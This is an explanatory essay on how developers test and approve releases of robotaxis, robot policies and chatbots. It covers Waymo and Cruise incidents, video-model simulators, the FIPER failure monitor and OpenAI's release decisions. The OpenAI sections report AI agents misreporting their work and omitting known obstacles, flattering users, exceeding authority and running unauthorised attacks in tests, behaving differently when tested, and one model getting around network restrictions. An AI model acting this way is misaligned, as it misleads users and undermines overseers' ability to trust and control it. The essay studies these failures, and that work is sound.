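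When a human driver misreads a row of cones, only that driver makes the mistake, but every car with the same software may make it. Seven cars that do so on one day therefore provide much less independent evidence than seven human drivers would, although they put more people at risk.

Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated its software to recognise roadworks better and slow down near them, and began resuming freeway service on 25 June. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere. Waymo said the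 recent construction-zone events had involved no injuries or collisions.

Waymo could have replayed the April and May events to check that the new software handled them, but passing would not prove that the software could handle the next construction zone. Uesato and colleagues faced the same limitation when they reran their simulated humanoid's earlier falls.

### What a hundred million miles can show

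RAND Corporation researchers Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety from road driving alone. They started from the accident rates of human drivers in the United States and used 95% confidence throughout.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
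| Miles with no such event, to show a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row comes from the rule of three, with 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million giving about 275 million. The third row requires about 96 events, because the relative uncertainty in a count shrinks only with the square root of the count. The last row also allows a 20% chance of missing a real improvement.

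A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other methods besides test driving to demonstrate safety before release.

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles in service without a driver by the end of 2025. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* repeats the company's claims that they have 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 91% fewer with serious injuries. In 2026, EVwire reported a newer company figure of 13 times fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of about 92%.

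Chance is very unlikely to explain differences this large. At the national rate in the table, human drivers would cause about 77 reported injuries in 100 million miles, and an 80% reduction would leave about 15. But the comparison depends on the human benchmark, which must cover similar streets and count the same kinds of crash, and the company itself published the result. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would still have about a one-in-three chance of causing no deaths in that distance.

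Even a correct average can hide a dangerous situation. If a share $q$ of all miles involves some rare condition, the overall crash rate is

$$\bar r=(1-q)\,r_0+q\,r_1,$$

where $r_0$ is the rate in ordinary driving and $r_1$ is the rate in the rare condition. Suppose the condition occurs in one mile in 100,000 and makes a crash 1,000 times as likely. The overall rate rises by only 1%, and a reduction of 80% compared with human drivers becomes 79.8%. Nobody would notice the change in a published comparison, but it would matter a great deal to a passenger in those conditions.

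Crash statistics miss some failures. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, and a car that blocks an ambulance or stops under a dead traffic light may not hit anything. These statistics also average over many software versions. The school-bus fault was introduced in one release and lasted about three months, so nobody could have detected it from miles driven on earlier versions. Similarly, miles driven on city streets provide little evidence of how a car will handle roadworks on a freeway.

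A good average safety record does not excuse a specific failure. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, who cited 12 times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers but still announced a recall. After the 2023 crash, Cruise's chief executive argued for keeping the cars running by calling the crash extremely rare and pointing to the company's overall safety record, although the car's response to such a collision had not changed. It would also be wrong to conclude from any one of these failures that robotaxis injure more people than human drivers do.

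### Who can stop a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Waymo's approval guidelines for new software versions, proposes criteria for assessing each version's remaining risk and discusses how a company should govern the final decision. The standard is the absence of unreasonable risk, so reviewers must judge how much risk is reasonable.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company checks, after approval, whether its cars' performance on the road meets the measures on which it based that approval. In the school-bus case, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided on 30 October to send out a correction ahead of the normal schedule. Its Safety Board decided on 2 December to conduct a recall, after looking at information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

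Both groups belong to the company. Outsiders differ in their power to object. In California, the DMV decides whether a company may operate without a safety driver, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may charge for rides. NHTSA can investigate a defect once cars are on the road. In the Austin case, NHTSA asked Waymo in an email (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*) whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, which the district had requested but could not require.

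Outsiders also depend on what a company tells them. The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the Public Utilities Commission, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators the next day. Cruise planned to show officials the full video and let them ask questions. Internet problems probably disrupted the video in three meetings, and nobody from Cruise pointed out that the car had moved again. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and said it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

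Koopman thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, since its cars had repeatedly got in the way of emergency crews. He argues that a driver in the car could have prevented the dragging. He also objects to letting developers dismiss a scenario because it seems unreasonable to them.

After the power cut he went further, arguing in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators who see a company mishandle a blackout should require proof that its cars would cope with an earthquake. Waymo promised better emergency plans, closer work with the city and more training for first responders, which are useful steps but don't prove that its cars would cope.

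CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before the DMV will consider lifting its freeway ban. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. By the rule of three, Waymo would need to test its cars at about 3,000 different construction zones, with no wrongful entries, to show that they wrongly enter fewer than one in 1,000.

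## Testing robot policies inside a video model learned from data

Waymo can test its cars at real roadworks with a specialist behind the wheel. Developers of general-purpose robots have more situations to test, because people can ask such a robot to do almost anything with whatever objects are in front of it. In some of those situations, a mistake would injure someone or break something valuable. One alternative to real-world testing is to let the policy act inside a generated video.

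*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind turned Veo 2, Google's video generator, into a simulator for testing policies for ALOHA 2, a two-armed tabletop robot.

### How a policy acts in a generated video

Veo 2 normally generates a video from a written description. Choromanski and colleagues trained it further on robot recordings, so that it takes an image of the present scene and a sequence of future robot poses and generates the images that should follow. A test run works as follows:

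1. The researchers supply a starting image from each of the robot's four cameras, tiled into one picture, and a written instruction.
2. The policy plans one second of movement, which consists of 50 actions.
3. The video model receives the resulting poses and generates what all four cameras would show.
4. The policy receives the generated images and plans its next movement. The run continues in this way for 8 seconds.
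5. A person watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

This is a closed-loop test, like those in driving simulators.

Choromanski and colleagues used a video model to test eight saved versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. The tests covered 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some instructions had spelling mistakes or were in another language. The team also ran the policies on real robots, and the whole study includes more than 1,600 real trials. In familiar scenes, the video model ranked the eight policies accurately. Its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were too low.

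### Unfamiliar objects and backgrounds

To create an unfamiliar scene, the researchers described an edit in words, and an image editor applied it to the overhead camera's picture. Another version of Veo 2 then generated matching pictures for the other three cameras. Each edit added a coloured cloth as background, a small soft toy as a distraction, a large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to pick up. To check the predictions, the researchers recreated the edited scenes on real tables as closely as they could.

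For the policy that did best in familiar scenes, the simulator predicted that soft toys would affect performance least, the background more and a new object most. The real trials supported this ranking. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but with only four pairs of numbers, unrelated values would reach 0.86 or higher about 7% of the time.

The study also reports a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.06. This measure penalises a simulator for putting two items in the wrong order, and the penalty is larger if their real success rates are far apart:

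$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,|R_i-R_j|\,v_{ij}.$$

$R_i$ is the real success rate of item $i$, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator orders items $i$ and $j$ wrongly and 0 otherwise. Suppose a simulator swaps the order of two of four conditions, and the real success rates of those two differ by 12 percentage points. Those two conditions each have a worst violation of 0.12 and the other two have none, so the MMRV, which is the mean over all four, is 0.06.

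Choromanski and colleagues also tested whether the simulator could rank five of the policies under each kind of change. It ranked them well for backgrounds and distractions. It was least useful for choosing between policies when the objects were new. That change lowered success rates the most, and every policy did poorly, so the policies were harder to tell apart.

A person watching the videos could also see how the policies failed, which a success rate alone would not show. For example, when the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana instead. Many of the failures with new objects were of this kind.

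### Hazards on the table

Choromanski and colleagues tested safety separately. They generated pictures of scenes containing a hazard, each with a request that was ambiguous or brought the robot close to a person. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to filter out cases in which the picture or the request alone showed what was safe. They also left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter could reject those without testing the policy.

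In one generated video, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand was near the block. It reached for the block and touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop while scissors were lying on it, which could have broken the screen. The researchers set up both scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour.

These discoveries are useful because one confirmed case shows that the policy has a fault. They don't show how often the policy is unsafe, or how many hazards the simulator would miss. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), a position paper on such simulators, classes the safety findings as qualitative. A video without an accident is much weaker evidence, partly because the video model simulates physical contact poorly, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while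 the gripper was handling another.

### A simulator built by hand

An earlier approach avoids invented objects by using an ordinary physics simulator. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built a set of test scenes called SIMPLER for two common robots. They replayed recorded actions and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated arm until it moved like the real one. They also put photographs of the real surroundings behind the simulated objects and covered those objects with textures copied from real ones.

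Across six policies and three groups of tasks, SIMPLER's results had an average correlation of 0.924 with real success, compared with 0.308 for an open-loop score, which is the policy's average error in reproducing recorded actions. The MMRV, a measure of errors in ranking the policies, was 0.056 for SIMPLER and 0.375 for the open-loop score. So for robot arms too, agreement with recordings was a poor guide to which policy worked best.

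SIMPLER also predicted that one policy, Octo-Base, would be more sensitive to the arm's appearance than another, RT-1-X, before anyone had tested this on a real robot. In simulation, Octo-Base never succeeded when the simulated arm had its original colours, but it succeeded 29.3% of the time after the researchers matched them to the real arm. Li, Hsu and colleagues then covered a real arm in gift wrap, and Octo-Base was again the more sensitive of the two.

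Building such scenes takes manual work, especially for objects with moving parts such as drawers. SIMPLER covers mostly rigid objects seen by fixed cameras, and it doesn't simulate a cloth or a zipped pouch. A video model can generate both from a description, but it can only predict how they behave from its training videos.

### Where the video model has to guess

A video model trained on skilled demonstrations learns from many successful grasps and few failed ones. If a weak policy closes the gripper beside a cup, the model may still show the cup rising, because closing the gripper usually lifted an object in the training recordings. *DreamTrue* (2026), a study of robot video models, found this error in its baseline models, which generated videos of completed tasks after failed grasps. The error was most obvious for policies that rarely succeeded.

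The resulting error in the success rate has a simple bound. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the model generates a wrong continuation for one second of movement, measured in the situations that appear in its training data. Let $C_\pi$ be the coverage coefficient from the earlier discussion of coverage, the largest factor by which the new policy meets a situation and action more often than the data do. Over $H$ seconds,

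$$|\hat p-p|\le H\,C_\pi\,\varepsilon,$$

where $p$ is the real success rate and $\hat p$ is the one in the video. This holds because a generated run has the same outcome as a real one unless the model makes at least one wrong continuation.

With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and a policy that behaves like the demonstrators ($C_\pi=1$), the error over 8 seconds is at most 0.8 percentage points. If the policy spends its time in situations 50 times rarer in the data, the bound rises to 40 points. For the policy that behaves like the demonstrators, a one-minute task would raise the bound from 0.8 to 6 points. Choromanski and colleagues name runs of a minute or more as a goal they have not reached. Real errors may be far below these bounds.

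Because $C_\pi$ differs from policy to policy, a simulator that predicts known policies well may still be wrong about a new one. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or benefits from an error in the simulator. In *BWM* (2026), predictions from a learned simulator called Ctrl-World for five policies had a correlation of 0.986 with results from a physics simulator. In *ProWorld* (2026), which tested Ctrl-World with other policies and real robots, the correlation was 0.33.

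One remedy is to train the simulator on failures. Results in *ProWorld*'s own model had a correlation of 0.93 with real results across 12 policy-task combinations, and training on recordings of failures raised it to 0.95. Another remedy is to train the simulator on recordings of a robot playing with objects by itself, as in *PlayWorld* (2026), where the correlation with real success was 0.88. Both remedies add situations that skilled demonstrations lack, but a new policy can still fail in a way that the added data doesn't include.

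Some tests also leave out the policy's responses to the generated images. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, but its video model receives each policy's whole sequence of actions in advance, so an error in the video cannot cause the policy to make another mistake.

### The right order and the wrong failure rate

A developer choosing the best of several policies needs to know only how they rank. Li, Hsu and colleagues intended SIMPLER for this use and say it is not meant to replace real trials. When they changed the assumed weight or friction of objects, success rates moved by up to 15%, but the simulator still ranked the policies well.

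A release reviewer usually needs an accurate failure rate, which a high correlation does not guarantee. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested two learned simulators on eight policies, using the physics simulator LIBERO as the reference. One, a publicly available video model that the researchers had adapted to the tasks, had a correlation of 0.91 with LIBERO. The table shows its results for the three best policies, calculated from the reported errors.

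| Success rate in LIBERO | Success rate in the video model | Failure rate in LIBERO | Failure rate in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | 67.0% | 21.0% | 33.0% |
| 82.0% | 69.3% | 18.0% | 30.7% |
| 85.0% | 66.7% | 15.0% | 33.3% |

The video model estimated the best policy's failure rate at more than twice the real rate and ranked that policy last of the three. The eight policies' success rates ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%, and as with the NAVSIM scores, including much weaker policies helped keep the overall correlation high.

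PrimeSim ranked all eight policies correctly, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points. That is accurate enough for many development decisions, but far too coarse to show whether a robot hurts someone once in 1,000 runs or once in 10,000. The test also compared PrimeSim with LIBERO, another simulator, rather than with real robots.

A fixed correction would not solve the problem, because the errors differ in direction. The Veo simulator made policies look worse than they were. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both of the learned simulators tested made tasks easier than they are in reality. On *ProWorld*'s fitted line, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 19% of the time, and one that really succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed about 84%. The 19% would have been 26% before the researchers added recordings of failures.

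Real trials can measure such an error for the policies and scenes they include. Choromanski and colleagues bought soft toys and ran the robots with them, so they could tell that their predictions for those toys were good.

### Raising an alarm while the robot works

If developers cannot find every failure before deployment, monitors can still detect signs of failure while the robot works. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops such monitors because robots in everyday places meet an open-ended range of situations and their errors compound. One of them, STAC, raises an alarm when a robot's successive plans are inconsistent.

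In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) describe another monitor, FIPER. They explain that developers cannot simply train a detector on examples of failure, because producing the examples would often endanger the robot and its surroundings, and because the possible failures are too varied to collect and label in full. FIPER, which combines two signals, therefore learns only from successful runs.

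The first signal is novelty. A policy converts each camera image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before it chooses an action. FIPER passes this embedding to two further networks. One has random, fixed settings, and the other learns to reproduce its output on successful runs:

$$s(o)=\lVert f(h(o))-g(h(o))\rVert.$$

Here $h(o)$ is the policy's embedding of the observation $o$, $g$ is the fixed network and $f$ is the trained one. The outputs of $f$ and $g$ are close for familiar embeddings and tend to differ for new ones. Because FIPER uses the policy's own embedding, a new tablecloth that hardly affects the embedding should not raise the score much.

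The second signal is uncertainty about what to do. The policies in this study choose actions partly at random, so FIPER samples many plans for the same observation and measures their entropy, which is fairly low when the plans form a few tight groups and higher when they scatter in all directions. Variance would be misleading because it can also be high when a robot has two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right.

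FIPER adds up each signal over a short period and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. The thresholds come from 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. Römer and colleagues prove that, for two of the three types of threshold they tried, the probability of a false alarm on a new successful run in familiar conditions does not exceed a chosen limit. They have no such guarantee for catching failures, and getting one would require examples of failure. Ten runs support only a loose limit on false alarms. If the threshold is the highest score in ten successful runs, the next successful run has about a 9% chance of exceeding it.

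The FIPER experiments used three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They varied conditions such as the size of the blocks or the starting position of the chair to cause failures. Accuracy in the table is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm. The last column gives the average alarm time in failed runs that FIPER caught, as a share of the maximum run length.

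| Type of threshold | Limit on false alarms proved | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Accuracy | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, changes during the run | No | 91% | 35% | 0.78 | 30% |
| Band, changes during the run | Yes | 72% | 16% | 0.78 | 47% |
| Constant | Yes | 59% | 13% | 0.73 | 45% |

Römer and colleagues report the first row as their main result. In that row, FIPER did better than the earlier monitors they tested, including STAC, which had an accuracy of 0.68 and raised its alarms at 42% of the longest run. On a task with a one-minute limit, FIPER's average alarm would come after 18 seconds. That is early in the run, but it does not measure how much time remains before the robot drops or hits something.

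The main result also comes from the one threshold without a proven limit on false alarms. The researchers chose the type of threshold and the length of the averaging period based on results from the same five tasks, so performance on a new task may be worse. Across those tasks, accuracy ranged from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for pushing the chair.

False alarms matter more when failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 runs. At the rates in the first row, FIPER would catch about 45 of those failures and interrupt about 330 successful runs, so only about one alarm in eight would be real. If each alarm calls a remote operator, a fleet of robots could produce a backlog like Waymo's during the power cut.

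FIPER may also miss failures in which a policy's plans are consistent but wrong. The plans of the robot that reached for the banana instead of the brush might have been very consistent, in which case the second signal would have stayed low. The robot that closed the laptop on the scissors did what the instruction asked, so a monitor that predicts task success might not have stopped it.

A monitor can learn about particular dangers if developers record examples of them. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on demonstrations that included failures, such as pushing a fragile object into a wall. The model predicts whether the robot's next few actions will lead to such a failure. If so, a second policy takes over and steers the robot away. During further training on real robots, this reduced the failures that required human help by 73.1%. The researchers had to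 decide beforehand which failures to demonstrate, and they kept the model fixed during the further training, so it could not learn from new failures.

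## Two release decisions at OpenAI: GPT-4o in 2025 and GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026

Chatbot developers have also released models with faults they had no test for. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a language model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had scored well in tests, but a few people had doubts about it. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did badly in the company's own tests.

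### How the GPT-4o update passed review

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the GPT-4o release. Sycophancy here means trying to please users by flattering them, but also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger or encouraging impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other changes involved the model's memory of past conversations and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

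Suppose an honest reply scores two points more than a flattering one on the main signal, and two separate changes each favour the flattering reply by 1.5 points. The honest reply still scores half a point higher with either change alone, but the flattering reply scores one point higher when both are made, so a developer who tested each change separately would not see the problem.

OpenAI reviewed new models in four ways:

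- In offline evaluations, it ran the model on fixed datasets covering maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness.
- Expert testers spent a long time talking to the model. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations, which could block a release, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Its tests for deception and invented facts mainly tracked progress and did not block releases.
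- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one.

The offline evaluations of the April update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back over these doubts but launched it because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

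The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Why the good results were misleading

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company's Model Spec, its published description of how models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. But research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, had not yet become part of the release process. Adding more questions of the existing kinds would not have exposed the problem, just as more levels from CoinRun's original generator would not have exposed the agent's failure there. A test for sycophancy is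 fairly easy to write once someone has identified the problem. A tester can show the model the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the replies.

The A/B test had a different problem, because some users prefer a reply that agrees with them. Suppose 55% prefer the flattering reply. A test with 100 comparisons could easily miss this preference, but one with 10,000 would almost certainly detect it and make the update look better. Someone who decides to quit a job after a chatbot's encouragement may click thumbs-up that evening and regret the decision months later.

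The A/B test was also not independent of the training, because it relied partly on users' ratings, and OpenAI had just started to train the model on the same kind of ratings. The users who rate ChatGPT's replies also write the prompts. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person does both.

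The expert testers noticed something, but their warning was too vague to show what was wrong or how much it mattered. Lambert estimates that such a review involves hundreds of signals, and that nearly all of them looked strong in this case. He argues that because researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores, they easily come to believe that the scores cover everything important.

However, the number of good scores should not have mattered much. If a maths score would be equally good whether or not the model flatters people, then even 300 such scores are no evidence about flattery. The testers' vague remark may have been the best evidence OpenAI had about this fault.

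### What OpenAI promised to change

After the rollback, OpenAI announced several changes to its release process:

- It would add tests for sycophancy and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would treat problems with deception, invented facts, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch.
- It would block launches on the basis of indirect measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good.
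- It would give more weight to spot checks and conversations with the model.
- In some cases, volunteers would try a model before its launch and give direct feedback.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

A sycophancy test only supplies the measurement that was missing. The promise to act on qualitative signals is more ambitious, because it could stop a release with a fault that nobody has identified. The promise leaves open how strong a tester's doubt must be to stop a release and what would resolve that doubt.

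### A model that went beyond its instructions

GPT-6.1 Astra was an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report, says the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was more deceptive, not always telling users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

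According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas. Jain also described a trade-off with "laziness", which means giving up too easily when a task becomes difficult. For example, if the user's account is locked when an agent tries to book a train, a lazy agent stops, while one that exceeds its authority resets the password without asking. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models and better at finishing difficult tasks without help. A reviewer who counted only completed tasks would have seen an improvement, much as OpenAI did when it relied on users' approval in 2025.

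This time OpenAI had tests for the relevant faults. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, lists tests of whether the model obeys warnings, whether it deceives users about coding work and what it does when its search tool is broken. OpenAI's public explanation of the decision was less specific. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that the information released did not show how likely GPT-6.1 Astra was to cause harm.

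Published results for two earlier models show how much the choice of test can matter. The table's first row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The second comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), as reported in Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target uses.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
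|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in a simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The newer model looks much better in one test and much worse in the other. This may be partly because completing an attack takes skill as well as a tendency to exceed instructions, and the newer model is more capable. AISI also tested without OpenAI's standard safeguards and cautioned that the models' awareness of being in a simulation could have affected the results. Neither row covers GPT-6.1 Astra, but together they suggest that a statement such as "worse at staying within scope" means little without a description of the test.

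### Who made the decision

Mint attributes the decision to the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks from advanced models, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards. Senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision but objected that nobody independent could check it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford told the Science Media Centre that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield asked for government-led regulation. In KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*, Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute called for independent, government-approved regulators to verify safety, and Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge said independent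 testing by bodies such as AISI was critical.

OpenAI made the announcement a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched products, so holding the model back probably had a commercial cost. But the decision does not show whether OpenAI will keep its 2025 promise about qualitative warnings. GPT-6.1 Astra had done poorly on alignment tests, which measure how well a model's behaviour matches what people want, so OpenAI did not have to choose between good scores and testers' unexplained doubts.

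### What OpenAI released instead

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the problems, keep the same base model for later versions and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. Barez had warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily fix its cause. He wanted evidence that any improvement would hold beyond those tests.

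OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short, but the comparison with GPT-6 doesn't show how much GPT-6.2 had improved on GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

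GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, known as evaluation awareness. This makes good scores harder to interpret, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. thezvi argues that OpenAI was losing ground if scores only stayed level while tests became more misleading.

### Review at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after that release, describes safety reviews that start well before launch. A model needs one review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's employees, and another before the public can use it. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring, and its most advanced models have no live internet access while in training. As a model gains access to more systems, the company relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls around it. The Safety Advisory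 Group may review these decisions, and a board committee may oversee them.

For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI had already introduced an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adds that developers should have to document the safety of a major reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, they would do this with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation. OpenAI describes this as a goal it has not yet reached.

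OpenAI can also stop work quickly. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got around network restrictions in September. A new control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Employees' everyday use of a model may reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but employees are unusual users. Lambert suggests that people at leading laboratories may miss problems because they use cleverly written prompts or special versions of a model. Someone who mostly asks for code is also unlikely to notice how the model responds to a lonely person.

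In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors to examine part of the process, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, the kind of check that could have revealed the missing sycophancy test. Another, Apollo Research, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions.

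thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of an earlier pledge to give them the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. A tester's feeling that a model is slightly off would be difficult to establish independently, so under these terms the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement.

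### What a careful reader can miss

A person who reads 300 independent conversations has a 74% chance of not seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, because $0.999^{300}$ is about 0.74. If she recognises the fault only half the times she sees it, her chance of missing it rises to 86%. If ten people each read a different 300 conversations, the chance that they all miss the fault is about 5%, provided they recognise it when they see it. If they all read the same 300, the chance that the fault doesn't appear in them stays at 74%.

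Sycophancy in the GPT-4o update was probably not this rare, since testers noticed a change and OpenAI saw the problem within days. A moderate change in a common behaviour is hard to detect for a different reason. Suppose the old model flatters users in 10% of conversations and the new one in 15%. A tester who reads 300 from each would expect about 30 cases from the old model and 45 from the new. Even if she counted them, two equally flattering models would differ by at least that much about 6% of the time by chance. If she didn't count, she might well say only that the new model felt slightly off.

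Some faults appear only over a whole conversation. Business Standard describes research that Anthropic, a rival developer, published in November 2026. In one example, a user gradually disguises a romance scam as help for a widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the conversation as a whole shows that the user intends to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having another model play the user and respond to each answer, and failing the tested model if any of its replies is inappropriate.

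Readers can also mistake a fluent answer for a correct one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were right. Training on human feedback made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. People accepted incorrect answers more often after this training, by 24 percentage points for questions about a text and 18 for programming problems. Those models are now old and the time limits were strict, but the reporting problems in OpenAI's 2026 agents create a similar risk. A reviewer who reads only an agent's summary will not know to look for an obstacle that the agent left out.

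Developers also use language models to judge far more text than people can read. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that these judges may rate longer answers more highly, or rate a reply that contains harmful information as safe because it also contains a warning. In a separate Anthropic test on proposals for AI safety research, a model's judgments matched those of experienced researchers in 60% of cases. That result is a reason to check safety judges' verdicts against people's, although it doesn't measure how reliable those judges are, because judging research proposals is a different task from judging conversations.

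### Whether an unexplained doubt should block a release

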